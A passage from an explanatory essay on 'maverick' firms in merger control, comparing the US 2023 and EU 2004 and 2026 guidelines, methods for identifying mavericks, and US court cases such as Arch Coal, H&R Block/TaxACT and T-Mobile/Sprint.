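Pricing algorithms appear under two other secondary factors. They make rivals easier to observe, and they can make rivals respond faster and more strongly to a price cut, which reduces the reward for competing.

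Faster responses by rivals can reduce a maverick's incentive to undercut them, even before a merger. In the four-firm example, C has a discount factor of 0.8 per period and will not keep to a price above $30. If software lets its rivals respond in half the time, C can cheat for only half as long before the price war begins. Its discount factor over the shorter period is about 0.89, above the 0.86 needed for it to keep to the monopoly price. C is then no longer a maverick, although its costs, plant and share have not changed. Under the 2023 wording, an analyst would have to check for such a change before relying on C's past behavior.

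*Guideline 3* does not use the phrase "parallel accommodating conduct", but the agencies still include the idea in their example of a firm that softens a competitive move because it expects rivals to respond in the same way.

The agencies are skeptical when merging firms argue that the structure of their industry makes coordination impossible. They require barriers to coordination much greater than those in other industries, and they describe such conditions as "exceedingly rare in the modern economy," partly because technology has made rivals easier to watch. The cruise lines' irregular fares, described earlier, are one example of such conditions.

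The 2023 guidelines remained in use after the change of administration. Assefi (2025), then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told staff in a memorandum, *Use of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, that the division would use them "until further notice," though he acknowledged they were "not necessarily perfect." The FTC adopted the same position, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that constantly changing the guidelines undermines the agencies' credibility. In early 2026 the Department of Justice's *Guidelines and Policy Statements* page listed no other merger guidelines, and nothing appears to have replaced them by December 2026.

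The guidelines' influence on courts is less certain. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Covington, observed that the agencies had not yet challenged deals on the guidelines' more aggressive theories. It was unclear whether the new leadership would rely on them.

### The European test: a record or an incentive

The European Commission reviews large mergers in the European Union and can prohibit any that would significantly impede effective competition. Its 2004 guidelines mention mavericks in two places.

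Paragraph 42 describes a maverick as a firm with a history of preventing or disrupting coordination, for example by not following its competitors' price increases. A firm also qualifies if its characteristics give it an incentive to favor strategies other than those its coordinating competitors would prefer. The reasoning that follows concerns incentives, though: if the merged firm adopted strategies like those of its competitors, they would all find it easier to coordinate.

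Under the screen in paragraph 20, the Commission is unlikely to find a problem in a market with a concentration index above 2,000 if the merger adds less than 150 points, unless special circumstances are present. One such circumstance is that a merging firm is a maverick with a high likelihood of disrupting coordination. A record of disruption alone seems insufficient, since the wording refers to what the firm is likely to do. If a merging firm meets this condition, the Commission cannot set the case aside because the firms are small, but this does not prove that the merger is harmful.

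The Commission must then show that firms could reach a common understanding, monitor each other and deter cheating, and that outsiders could not undo the result. The last three conditions come from the *Airtours* judgment of 2002. The loss of a maverick is relevant to these conditions but does not replace them. In the United States, the agencies may draw their conclusion directly from this factor.

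### The European revision of 2026

The 2004 text is about to lapse. The Commission published a draft replacement on 30 April 2026, took comments until 26 June and adopted the final guidelines on 7 December. They apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

In its summary of the final text, reproduced in EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the Commission promises to "update and refine" the guidance on coordination. European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026), the press release for the April draft, uses the same phrase. Neither mentions mavericks. The draft is therefore a guide to the Commission's thinking, but its wording may differ from the text that will apply in January.

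The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) keeps almost the same definition of a maverick as the 2004 guidelines. The firm must have either a history of disrupting coordination or characteristics that give it an incentive to choose differently from its rivals. The draft drops the example of a firm that fails to follow price increases. It also says a merger can make coordination more likely by eliminating "a firm with a disruptive presence", which is close to the 2023 U.S. wording. A firm that competes hard without affecting coordination may still count as an "important competitive force" in the assessment of head-to-head competition.

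The larger changes are to what the Commission must show about the rest of the market. The draft describes following a market leader, for instance in its price increases, as one of the easiest ways for firms to reach a common understanding. Firms that coordinate this way need less information about each other and don't need similar costs or capacity. Coordination does not have to include every firm in the market, and a fringe of small sellers may do little to prevent it.

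The draft also makes deterrence easier to establish. In most cases the prospect of a return to normal competition is enough, and the European Commission would not need to prove that any firm had threatened or carried out a punishment. In the four-firm example, normal competition means a price of zero. C could face no harsher punishment, yet it still cheats above $30. A threat that deters most firms may not deter a maverick, so the Commission would still have to ask what each firm stands to lose.

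Like the U.S. text, the draft states that large datasets and artificial intelligence may help firms monitor or forecast each other's prices, which can make a market observable even when prices are not public. The Commission is also concerned that competitors may buy automated pricing from the same outside provider, a concern *Guideline 3* does not spell out. Both authorities discuss these tools only as aids to coordination and do not consider whether an algorithm might disrupt it.

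A maverick can also help merging firms defend their deal under the draft. Coordination may be sustainable if outsiders cannot meaningfully disrupt it or have no incentive to. If two other firms merge and the maverick stays independent, the merging firms can argue that it will keep disrupting attempts to raise prices. The Commission would then need a reason to think that the maverick would fail or join the coordination.

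Guidelines matter differently in Europe because the European Commission must justify any departure from its own. It therefore cannot simply ignore one of the conditions when a merger involves a maverick, though the draft guidelines give it more ways to satisfy them.

### One merger under both tests

Suppose four firms make paper cups for restaurant chains, with 40, 34, 24 and 2 percent of sales. The smallest has enough machines to supply 15 percent of the market. It has twice refused to follow price increases that the largest firm announced and the other two adopted. Contracts are confidential, and each chain orders different cups. The firm with 24 percent now wants to buy the smallest.

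The merger would add 96 points to the concentration index and bring it to 3,432. In a market this concentrated, the U.S. presumption of harm requires an increase of more than 100 points, and the screen in the 2004 European guidelines is 150. The increase is below both thresholds, so a challenge based on coordination depends largely on whether the smallest firm is a maverick. It qualifies under both sets of guidelines because it has a record of resisting price increases, and its idle machines give it a reason to continue.

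In the United States, the agencies may conclude from the loss of this maverick that the merger materially increases the risk of coordination. The merging firms would reply that coordination is difficult because nobody can detect a secret discount on a custom order. The agencies think such obstacles are rarely enough to rebut their conclusion, although a court might give the argument more weight.

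Under the 2004 European guidelines, the Commission itself must explain how the cup makers would monitor each other. Confidential contracts and varied orders make monitoring difficult, so the Commission might clear a merger that the U.S. agencies would challenge. The April draft narrows this difference. The Commission could argue that the firms need only follow the largest one's announced increases, which are public, and that pricing software would help them notice discounts. It would still need evidence that the firms could detect enough discounting for the increases to last.

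Now suppose that, before the merger, the smallest firm signs a ten-year contract that keeps all its machines busy. It can no longer take customers from the others, so it fails the 1992 test. It probably also fails the 2023 test, because it has lost the incentive behind its earlier behavior. In Europe its history still fits the definition of a maverick, but the Commission must also show that the merger affects competition, and buying a firm that has stopped disrupting the market may have little effect. The firm's history would help the Commission's case mainly if the firm could soon compete for customers again, perhaps by buying more machines.

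## How to tell whether a firm is a maverick

*Maverick Firms and Merger Policy* (Bromfield, 2015) describes three methods that Baker proposed for identifying a maverick. The first, which he called revealed preferences, is to study how firms have behaved, especially which of them cut prices or refuse to raise them. The second, which he called natural experiments, is to examine what happened to prices across the market when something changed for one firm alone. The third is to look for a priori factors, such as low costs or spare capacity, that would give a firm a reason to disrupt coordination. Authorities also read the firms' internal documents.

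### A record of refusing price increases

In Baker's airline example, the analyst looks for the airline that keeps the others from raising fares across their networks. News reports from the period point to Northwest. In October 1998 six other large airlines raised their fares, then withdrew the increases when Northwest did not follow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Carriers Rescind Fare Increases* (1998), this was the ninth failed attempt that year, and Northwest had stopped most of the earlier ones too. In February 2003 Continental added $10 each way to its fares on a Friday, and most of the large airlines matched it by the end of the weekend. The airlines withdrew the increases on Monday because Northwest had refused to match them. The Vindicator's *Northwest says no to raising passenger fares* reported three such failures in 60 days.

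The collapse of these increases is more informative than Northwest's refusal to match them. If the other airlines had kept their higher fares while Northwest kept its fares low, Northwest would have gained some passengers without limiting their prices. An analyst should therefore list every attempted increase, including the successful ones, and note who proposed it, who matched it and how long it lasted.

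Northwest's reasons for refusing are less clear. In 1998 it had labor trouble and may have needed to win passengers back, which would be a temporary reason. The Los Angeles Times also suggested that the October increase may have failed partly because the government had just sued over Northwest's bid for a controlling stake in Continental. A firm's pricing is weaker evidence once the firm knows an authority is investigating it.

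A refusal may also be partial. Business Travel News' *NW Kills Price Hike, Keeps Fuel Surcharge Alive* called Northwest the "traditional price hike spoiler" but reported that it had matched a $10 increase in some markets, on fares where it thought the increase would last. It withdrew these increases only after its competitors withdrew theirs. Northwest may therefore have held fares down on some routes and matched its competitors' increases on others. The Justice Department usually treats travel between two cities as a market, so a firm's reputation across its whole network is not enough to show which markets a merger would harm.

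A firm with no record of refusing may still be the maverick. In the earlier four-firm example, firm C would undercut any price above $30, and the others know this, so they never try to charge more. C charges $30 like everyone else in every period. Its record looks perfectly cooperative, even though C is the reason the price is not $50. Refusals appear only when the other firms misjudge the maverick's limit or when the limit changes.

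### Shocks that affect one firm

Baker's second method can detect a maverick like C. If a fire destroys 10 units of C's idle capacity, C can still serve all its customers but has less to gain from cheating. The price that the four firms can sustain therefore rises from $30 to $50. A fire that destroys 20 of A's 100 units does not change the price, because A was not the firm closest to cheating.

The example is easy to interpret because the fire destroys only idle capacity. If it had reduced C's output, the price might have risen simply because there was less to buy. An increase in one firm's costs is also harder to interpret, since rivals may raise their prices slightly even without coordinating. To identify a maverick, the analyst needs a market response out of proportion to the firm's size, and preferably a similar shock to another firm that had little effect.

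Northwest's labor trouble is a rough real example. If it explains the 1998 refusals, then a problem at one airline held down fares at six others, as one would expect if Northwest was the maverick. But the effect might have ended with the labor trouble.

Analysts who cannot find a suitable shock sometimes compare similar markets. *Maverick*, by Engel and Ockenfels, cites work by Eckert and West on gasoline prices in Ottawa and Vancouver. Tacit collusion seemed equally feasible in both cities, but prices were much more varied and volatile in Ottawa, a difference attributed to a maverick there. With only two cities to compare, some other difference between them could explain the result. Volatile prices are also not necessarily low.

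### Costs, spare capacity and size

Structural signs are the easiest evidence to collect. New Zealand's merger guidelines list low costs, excess capacity (especially at a firm with a small share) and an unusual business model as features of a maverick. As the four-firm example showed, such features matter only in relation to what a firm would get from coordinating. The analyst should compare all the firms in the market, because the suspected maverick may have less spare capacity for its size than a rival nobody had considered.

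Structural evidence is more useful for ruling out mavericks than for identifying them. A firm with no spare capacity and no quick way to add any cannot take many customers from its rivals. High costs can also suggest that a firm is not a maverick, as they did for the coal producer Triton in a 2004 court case.

Engel and Ockenfels point out that low costs or ample capacity should make a firm large, yet authorities often describe mavericks as small. They suggest several reasons why a small firm might price aggressively. For example, a newcomer may have to do so because customers find it costly to switch suppliers, and a firm in financial distress may care more about cash now than about future profits. An analyst who claims that a small firm has the lowest costs in its market should be able to explain why it has not grown. If the firm is neither new nor short of capacity, its costs may not be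 as low as they look.

### Internal documents and testimony

Rivals' internal documents can show how much they worry about a firm. The Justice Department used such documents in 2013 to challenge a plan by the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI) to take over Grupo Modelo, the maker of Corona. ABI already owned half of Modelo and wanted the rest. Modelo had about 7 percent of U.S. beer sales. Lang's *The Maverick Theory* recounts the Department's allegation that Modelo kept its prices steady when ABI led price increases, and took sales from both ABI and MillerCoors, the other large brewer. ABI's staff had written that the "lack of Price increase in Corona" was putting pressure on their own premium brands.

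This is good evidence that Modelo limited ABI's prices. But Corona would also limit the prices of a brewer that wasn't trying to coordinate, because that brewer's customers could still switch to Corona. Showing that Modelo was a maverick also requires evidence that ABI and MillerCoors were following each other's price increases and would have raised prices further without Modelo. The ideal document would be a note in which a rival explained that it had shelved a price increase because it expected one particular firm not to follow.

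Analysts have to consider why someone wrote a company document. A sales manager may boast about an aggressive plan that the company never carries out, and someone writing after merger talks began may have had the competition authority in mind. Analysts can check prices and sales to see whether the plan had any effect.

Testimony has similar problems. Bromfield found that the European Commission usually identifies mavericks by qualitative reasoning, including the opinions of other companies in the market. He warns that a merging firm may want to understate how disruptive it is, while a company that opposes the merger may exaggerate it. A lack of objections from rivals is not reassuring either. In the four-firm example, A and D also profit when B buys C, so they have no reason to complain.

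### Attempts to measure maverick behavior from prices

In *Empirical approaches for identifying maverick firms* (2008), Breunig and Menezes tried to find mavericks among Australian mortgage lenders without choosing suspects in advance. They used interest rates from January 2003 to October 2006, mainly for a basic variable-rate mortgage that almost every lender offered.

The first measure is the average gap between a lender's rate and the market's mean rate. Lenders that charge borrowers less than the mean look more like mavericks.

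The second measure concerns timing. When Australia's central bank raises its cash rate, borrowing becomes more expensive for all lenders. An earlier version of the study, Breunig and Menezes' *Maverick Firms*, notes that the bank did this five times during the period. A lender scores points for being slow to pass on an increase and loses points for being slow to pass on a cut. Bromfield gives the formula, which in simplified form is

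score = (rises followed × average delay) + (rises ignored × L) − (cuts followed × average delay) − (cuts ignored × L) + (unprovoked cuts × L) − (unprovoked rises × L).

Delays are in weeks. L is the 90th percentile of the lenders' average delays, with separate values for rate rises and cuts. An unprovoked change is one that does not follow a move by the central bank. A lender that immediately copies every central bank move and makes no other changes scores zero.

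A lender called ASHL scored highest on both measures, but Breunig and Menezes noticed that it had ignored the central bank's two increases in 2003, then made one large increase of its own, and afterwards followed the central bank about as closely as the large banks did. This pattern can produce a high score. If L is six weeks, ignoring two increases adds 12 points and one independent increase subtracts only 6, even if it brings the lender's rate back to its rivals'. Borrowers did pay less for a while, but the high score is little reason to expect the lender to keep behaving this way.

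Many lenders that did well on one measure did poorly on the other. Breunig and Menezes concluded that discounts and timing are distinct parts of maverick-like behavior, and considered the attempt to identify a maverick only partly successful.

Bromfield repeated the exercise for UK savings accounts, using interest rates from 2000 to 2009. He narrowed a dataset covering 168 banks and building societies to instant-access accounts that paid interest annually, which left 112 providers. Since savers want high rates, he reversed the signs. He then tried two other statistical methods, one of which separately measures how fully a bank passes on rises and cuts in the Bank of England's rate. The three approaches gave contrasting results, and Bromfield used the last, which he preferred, to pick the most likely mavericks.

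Both studies identify firms that treat customers well, but neither of Breunig and Menezes' measures tests whether the other lenders would have charged more without ASHL. To find out, an analyst would need to compare rivals' prices before and after a change that affected only ASHL.

### A laboratory test of an aggressive newcomer

Engel and Ockenfels tested whether a person's competitiveness could make a market more competitive. A few days before the main experiment, participants made 32 choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. Some, whom Engel and Ockenfels call rivalistic, were willing to give up money to increase their lead over the stranger.

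The experiment had 31 markets with three sellers each. Two incumbents chose quantities for ten rounds while the third seller, the newcomer, watched. Then all three sold for another ten rounds. The price was 100 minus the total quantity, and production cost nothing. The newcomer was rivalistic in 9 markets, selfish (interested only in their own earnings) in 11, and willing to give up money to benefit another person in the other 11.

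On average, the type of newcomer made no difference, but it did matter where the incumbents had been restricting their output. If two incumbents maximize their joint profit, each sells 25 units and the price is 50. The fitted equation implies that the price then falls to about 45 when a generous newcomer joins, but to about 34 when a rivalistic one does. In theory, two incumbents who compete independently sell 33 units each. Where the incumbents had each been selling more than about 31, a rivalistic newcomer did not increase competition.

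This result supports the view that a maverick matters most in a market where firms are already coordinating. It gives less support to the idea that a maverick needs a competitive temperament, because a selfish newcomer lowered the price just as much, to about 33. An analyst may be able to explain a maverick's behavior by ordinary self-interest.

The incumbents' response also depended on how closely their earlier choices had matched. If the two had been selling similar quantities before a rivalistic newcomer arrived, they did not significantly cut their own sales in response to its high sales. Engel and Ockenfels suggest that a well-established understanding may be harder to break up. They also describe an earlier auction experiment by Li and Plott. Once eight bidders were colluding perfectly, Li and Plott secretly changed the value of two items for two rounds. A price war followed, but the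 bidders eventually went back to colluding. A brief change in incentives may therefore disrupt collusion only temporarily.

Only nine people played the rivalistic newcomer, and nearly all of them were only mildly rivalistic. Most participants were students. The experiment also added a seller to a market, whereas a merger removes one, and incumbents who have adjusted to a maverick might not return to their old behavior when it leaves.

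### Whether acquirers target low-price firms

If mavericks hold prices down, rivals have a motive to buy them. *Essays on Antitrust and Regulatory Economics* (Kulick, 2017) reports evidence that acquirers in the U.S. ready-mix concrete industry targeted plants with below-average prices. It uses Census Bureau data from 1977 to 1992 on more than 400 plants involved in mergers between competitors.

Prices rose after mergers between plants near each other, including at nearby plants that had not merged. Productivity improved at the acquired plants, but not by enough to offset the price increases. The increases appeared only after the government relaxed its merger standards in the mid-1980s. Kulick estimates that the mergers cost concrete buyers about $170 million in 1987 dollars, roughly 4 percent of sales in the affected markets.

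These results fit the argument that acquirers seek out mavericks, but other explanations fit too. Kulick also finds that more productive plants charge somewhat less, so acquirers may have been looking for efficient plants. Prices at nearby plants could have risen because each owner responded independently to the merged firm's higher price. And a plant whose price is unusually low one year will often charge more later whether or not anyone buys it, so it matters that Kulick also made estimates that take earlier prices into account. Showing that acquirers were buying mavericks would require evidence that the plants with low prices had been limiting coordination.

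### Firms that analysts mistake for mavericks

Discounters are easy to mistake for mavericks. Imagine a paint company that sells a plain product for $20 a can while its rivals coordinate on $30 for a better one. Each time they raise their price by $3, it does the same. Its price is always the lowest, and it would do very well on Breunig and Menezes' first measure, but it is going along with the group. It would be a much better candidate if it had stayed at $20 and forced its rivals to withdraw their increase. The analyst should check whether the price gap widens when the rivals try to raise prices, and whether they then reverse the increase.

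A fringe firm may refuse every price increase but have little effect, because it can serve only a few more customers. The analyst can estimate how many sales the firm could take from the group within a few months and whether losing them would make a price increase unprofitable. Earlier increases that lasted without the firm's cooperation are strong evidence that it is only a fringe firm. Northwest's record is persuasive evidence that it was more than that, because larger airlines repeatedly gave up their increases when it held out.

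Past conduct becomes misleading when a firm's incentives change. AccessWDUN reported that Northwest announced fare increases in June 2005, and that American, Continental and Delta said they had matched the increases on its lowest fares. An analyst who relied on Northwest's record from 1998 to 2003 would have expected it to block such increases.

Even so, the 2005 episode does not prove that Northwest had stopped being the maverick. Northwest may still have been the airline closest to cheating, but with higher costs that raised the fare it was willing to keep to. The whole group could then have charged more, and Northwest would have been a natural airline to announce the increase, because the others had been waiting for its consent. To tell which happened, the analyst would have to find out why Northwest had refused earlier and whether that reason still applied.

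The same question arises when a deal might change a firm's incentives. When Northwest planned an alliance with Delta and Continental, the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked whether the alliance would moderate Northwest's "maverick" influence on pricing. Closer ties do not always have this effect. Northwest was already Continental's partner when it refused to fully match the $10 fare increase that Continental had led. An analyst would need to show which terms of a new alliance would make Northwest lose more by charging a low fare than before.

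### Is the label too elastic?

Skeptics argue that an authority can call almost any small company a maverick. Truth on the Market's *Merger Lore*, a commentary from the International Center for Law and Economics, complains that there is always a reason to block a merger: it creates a monopoly if the firm is too big, leads to coordination if the firms are not that big, and eliminates a maverick if the firm is small.

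A follow-up, Truth on the Market's *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020), argues that theories of mavericks are too easy to invent. It considers a player in a merger experiment who bids low and resists being bought. The player may believe they have a special talent for choosing the winning price, or they may be a beginner who has not understood the game. Both explanations fit the behavior, but they have almost opposite implications for whether a takeover would be harmful.

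The main reply is that the proper test excludes most small firms. An authority has to identify which firms would coordinate and on what terms, and then show that the suspected maverick's incentive to depart from those terms limits what the others can do. A discounter that follows every price increase fails the test, and so does a small firm that cannot expand. In the four-firm example, only firm C passes.

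The available figures do not suggest that authorities call every small target a maverick, though they also do not show that the agencies chose the right firms. Kwoka and colleagues cite a study which found that the FTC alleged the loss of a maverick in nearly 20 percent of the mergers it challenged over coordinated effects between 1993 and 2003. In Europe, a review of 274 merger investigations since 2000 found references to mavericks in 22, and the Commission successfully argued the point in five. Kwoka and colleagues add that U.S. agencies usually mention a maverick to support a case that rests mainly on other concerns.

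The skeptics are more convincing when they say the label is applied inconsistently. Lang suggests that the government could have used the maverick theory against Whirlpool's 2006 purchase of Maytag, reportedly a high-cost producer, even though high costs had counted against calling Triton a maverick two years earlier. Whirlpool ended up with more than 70 percent of the market for washers and dryers, an obvious reason for concern whether or not Maytag was a maverick. Lang expects future administrations to use the theory unpredictably.

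Airline mergers raise a similar problem. Kwoka and colleagues note that the Justice Department opposed the merger of US Airways and American partly because US Airways offered disruptive low fares on connecting flights. A few years earlier, the Department had let Southwest buy AirTran, another low-cost airline, without expressing concern about the loss of a maverick. The facts may have justified different outcomes, but the Department did not explain why it treated the two mergers differently. Merging companies also use the label loosely. The baby food makers Heinz and Beech-Nut, neither known as a maverick, argued that merging would help them act like one against the market leader.

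The objection therefore applies more strongly to a loose definition, such as a firm with "a disruptive presence," than to a test based on incentives. But the incentive test is harder to apply, and the studies of mortgages and savings accounts show that even detailed price data may not identify one firm as the maverick. An authority can make its claim that a firm is a maverick easier to check by stating in advance what evidence would count against it, such as an earlier price increase that lasted even though the firm refused to follow.

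## How US courts have judged the loss of a maverick

US courts usually begin a merger case with market concentration, not with whether the target is a maverick. *Horizontal Mergers* (Collins, 2014), a set of lecture slides for Yale law students, describes the usual three steps, which come from *Baker Hughes*. The government first shows that the merger would raise concentration enough to trigger the structural presumption. The merging firms then produce evidence that the concentration figures are misleading. If they do, the government has to persuade the court, on all the evidence, that harm is reasonably probable. The stronger the government's figures, the more evidence the merging firms need. The government can therefore win a case with strong figures without proving that the target is a maverick, and such proof matters most when the figures are weak.

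### A coal producer with high costs and idle capacity

In *FTC v. Arch Coal* (2004), the market figures did little to support the government's case. Five companies mined coal in the southern Powder River Basin of Wyoming. Arch wanted to buy one of them, Triton, keep its North Rochelle mine and sell its other mine, Buckskin, to a newcomer, Kiewit. In a 2005 statement on the case, the FTC acknowledged that the deal was unlike most mergers it challenged because the number of producers stayed at five.

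The FTC argued that the three largest producers, Arch, Peabody and Kennecott, would hold back output together, and it had some striking evidence. In May 2000 Arch announced that it would cut production at one mine by up to 10 million tons a year and would not expand until prices rose. Six days later its chief executive highlighted this restraint in a speech, and a customer recalled that people from Triton, Peabody and Kennecott were in the room. A year later he showed a slide that listed "fewer producers, so greater potential for discipline" among the changes in the industry.

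None of the other producers followed Arch, and Arch did nothing to punish them. Power companies bought most of their coal through sealed bids and kept the winning prices confidential, so a producer would learn late, if ever, that a rival had undercut it. Judge John Bates concluded that the producers could conceivably coordinate but were unlikely to. He treated Arch's failure to win followers as a sign that the market was competitive. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies might instead treat it as a failed attempt to coordinate, and therefore as a warning that the producers could coordinate in the future.

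Bates judged whether Triton was a maverick by the 1992 definition, under which a maverick has a greater incentive to deviate than its rivals. He added, from Scheffman and Coleman, that where suppliers bid for contracts, a maverick must bid aggressively enough and often enough to make the others bid lower. Triton did not do this. Its North Rochelle mine had some of the highest costs in the basin, and Triton had bank debts to service, so it asked for a price that covered its costs plus a profit and waited for the lower-cost mines to sell out. Triton's managers called this the "last mine standing" strategy. Customers testified that its bids often came in last.

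Triton had idle capacity, which the 1992 guidelines treat as a possible incentive to cheat. Bates gave it no weight because Triton could not use it at a reasonable cost. The four-firm example supports his reasoning. Firm C's idle plant holds the price at $30 because C can produce at no cost. If each unit cost C $50 to make, C would gain nothing by undercutting the monopoly price of $50, and the other three could charge that price.

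Bates also considered which other firms might disrupt the market. RAG, a producer outside the big three, planned to raise its output from 44 million to 60 million tons a year, and in one document it called its Belle Ayr mine a "sleeping giant." Kiewit planned to expand Buckskin. Bates thought both firms were better placed to act as mavericks after the merger than Triton would have been without it.

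The finding about Triton seems sound, since its costs, bids and plans all support it. Bates's skepticism about the FTC's broader theory is more debatable. According to the National Law Journal (2004), he called the theory "novel" and said that future tacit coordination was speculative and difficult to prove. The appeals court did not consider the theory novel, but it refused to delay the deal. In 2005 the FTC chose not to continue the case before its own administrative judge. One commissioner would have continued it, because the market had become more transparent since the deal and there were signs that producers were signaling prices to each other.

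### Tax software and a dispute over a word

In 2011 the Justice Department sued to stop H&R Block from buying TaxACT, which sold low-priced software for people who prepare their own tax returns. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had 62.2 percent of the market, H&R Block 15.6 percent and TaxACT 12.8 percent. The department warned in its complaint that removing "this maverick" would leave "a virtual duopoly."

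The merger would have added about 400 points to a concentration index that already stood at 4,291, which was enough to trigger the presumption. Collins points out that the court then expected the companies to show there would be no coordinated effects, even though the guidelines expect the agencies to have a theory of harm. The Department could probably have won without calling TaxACT a maverick.

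The Department argued at length anyway that TaxACT was a maverick, and introduced a press release in which TaxACT had called itself one. Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the press release as "semantic gotcha." She complained that the Department had offered no clear standard for telling a maverick from any other aggressive competitor. At times it relied on TaxACT's low prices, and at others it seemed to treat almost any competitive move by TaxACT as disruptive. H&R Block and Intuit had also been aggressive and innovative.

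Howell asked instead whether TaxACT consistently played a role in the market "that constrains prices," and decided that it did. Her main evidence was an episode in the Free File Alliance, a group of software companies that offer free federal tax returns under an arrangement with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). TaxACT made its free product available to everyone. Intuit proposed limiting the companies' free offers, and TaxACT objected. H&R Block, Intuit and others then lobbied the IRS, which imposed limits that were still in force at the time of the trial.

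Howell concluded from this that TaxACT's incentives differed from those of its larger rivals, H&R Block and Intuit, and that those two could act together to protect a common interest. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Companies can lobby openly, and the IRS could enforce the limits once it had set them, but H&R Block and Intuit would have had to police any tacit understanding about prices themselves. Howell found that they could easily do so, however, because the companies advertise their prices and features online to millions of people.

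Howell then considered how the merger would change TaxACT's incentives. An independent TaxACT gave up little when a customer chose its free product. H&R Block sold more expensive software, so after the merger, each customer who chose the free product might otherwise have paid the merged firm more. The merged firm would therefore have a reason to put new features only in the paid versions. The companies promised to keep TaxACT's prices unchanged for three years, but she saw that the merged firm could make customers worse off without changing the list price.

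The judge also did not expect another company to replace TaxACT. The next-largest companies, TaxHawk and TaxSlayer, had 3.2 and 2.7 percent of the market. TaxHawk's co-founder testified that it was a "lifestyle" company whose owners liked their free time, and that it would probably need another decade to support every tax form. TaxSlayer spent heavily on advertising at sports events, but its share had hardly changed since 2006. In the coal case, by contrast, the possible replacements had low costs and detailed plans to expand.

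Howell's question is more useful than the maverick label because a court can answer it with evidence. It is also broader than the incentive test. A cheap product constrains its rivals' prices even when those rivals are not coordinating, so a yes does not establish whether losing the product would cause coordinated or unilateral harm. The distinction hardly mattered in this case because Howell found both kinds of harm likely.

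### Whether T-Mobile would keep fighting

In the next case, the maverick was the buyer rather than the target. T-Mobile agreed to buy Sprint for $26 billion, which would reduce the number of national wireless carriers from four to three. The Justice Department settled with the companies on terms meant to turn Dish Network, a satellite television company, into a new fourth carrier. A group of states had already sued to stop the merger and went to trial despite the settlement. In their proposed findings, the State attorneys general (2020) argued that the market's structure alone made the deal presumptively illegal, and that the deal would make coordination more likely in a market already vulnerable to it.

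In *New York v. Deutsche Telekom AG*, a case named after T-Mobile's parent, Judge Victor Marrero ruled in February 2020 that T-Mobile and Sprint could merge. Cablefax's *T-Mobile, Sprint Allowed to Merge* quotes him calling T-Mobile "a maverick that has spurred the two largest players" in the industry, AT&T and Verizon. The dispute was about what T-Mobile would do once it was roughly their size.

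Judge Marrero expected T-Mobile to keep taking customers from AT&T and Verizon after merging with Sprint. MLex's *T-Mobile-Sprint judge rules for companies* reports that he compared the company to a boxer who has worked for years to reach a title fight and is "not likely to pull punches" when he gets there. The law firm Weil (2020) notes that he considered executives' testimony the best guide to how the merged firm would behave, and gave economic models less weight because the industry was changing quickly.

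The boxing comparison assumes that the merged carrier would still compete hard, which the states disputed. A boxer can win only by beating the champion, whereas three carriers of similar size may all earn more by competing less. In the four-firm example, the merged firm has 40 percent of sales to protect whether B buys C or C buys B, so it stops undercutting the others even if C's managers are in charge. Executives who testify for their own merger also have an interest in promising to compete.

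Marrero's better argument was that the merger would produce savings. He found that they would be substantial, though somewhat smaller than predicted, and considered them verifiable largely because of T-Mobile's record with an earlier merger. Lower costs and a larger network can give a carrier more reason to cut prices. Whether this outweighs the effect of having more customers to protect depends on the size of each effect. A judge who sets the economic models aside has little basis for comparing them.

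Marrero took a much bleaker view of Sprint. RCR Wireless News' *Insights from the Sprint/T-Mobile US merger ruling (Part 2)* reports that Sprint too had responded to its troubles with low prices and unusual plans, so the merger arguably involved two mavericks. But Marrero wrote that Sprint was close to insolvency by 2013, and that its later attempt to build a network cheaply had "failed massively." Another article in the RCR Wireless News series reports from his ruling that Sprint had installed 2,000 of a planned 75,000 small cells (low-power antennas) and one of a planned 35,000 poles, which it soon took down. It was spending about $1.3 billion on its traditional network, while its competitors were each spending at least $6 billion on theirs. On this view, Sprint's low prices were weak evidence of how hard it could compete in future.

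In *District Court Opinion in States' Challenge to Sprint-T-Mobile Marks New Low*, the American Antitrust Institute objected that Marrero had barely applied the three-step procedure. It said he had mixed up the government's initial case with the companies' evidence on savings and the settlement with Dish.

### What happened to wireless prices

Economists and consultants still disagree about whether the merger hurt customers. Falling prices after the merger would not show that it was harmless, because prices were already falling. The Cato Institute's *No Cozy Triopoly* notes that the official price index for wireless service fell nearly 60 percent between early 1999 and early 2018. Collins explains that the agencies count a slower decline as a price increase.

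The consultancy Rewheel found such a slowdown when it compared the monthly prices of plans with 50 gigabytes of data and at least 1,000 minutes of calls, according to Total Telecom's *US mobile customers harmed by T-Mobile's Sprint purchase, according to report*. US prices had been falling before the merger, but afterwards they stopped falling or fell much more slowly, while prices in other countries continued to decline. Customers who brought a class action in 2022 alleged that all three carriers had begun to raise their prices and fees.

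Crandall and Hazlett (2025), in *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint*, reached the opposite conclusion. They looked at network investment, service quality, market shares and profits as well as prices, and judged the data consistent with gains for consumers, which is a weaker claim than that consumers gained. The two studies may differ partly because Rewheel held the plan fixed, which leaves out most network improvements. The industry was also building 5G networks in the same years, and neither study can show what four carriers would have charged.

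These results show even less about whether the carriers are coordinating. Prices might have risen because each carrier faced fewer competitors, even if none of them competed less aggressively in the expectation that the others would do the same. And customers could have gained from a better network even if T-Mobile had become less willing to undercut its rivals.

### When the maverick is failing

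In January 2024, Judge William Young blocked JetBlue's $3.8 billion purchase of Spirit, an airline that sold very cheap basic fares and charged extra for almost everything else. JetBlue planned to refit Spirit's planes with fewer seats and fly them under its own brand. Young found that this would harm travelers who depended on Spirit's fares. Spirit was already losing money, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in November 2024 and again in August 2025.

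The bankruptcies weaken the case for the ruling, since a maverick that cannot stay in business will not hold prices down for long. Some critics go further and see them as proof that the ruling was a mistake. But the merger should be compared with what was most likely to happen without it, and several outcomes are possible for a failing company.

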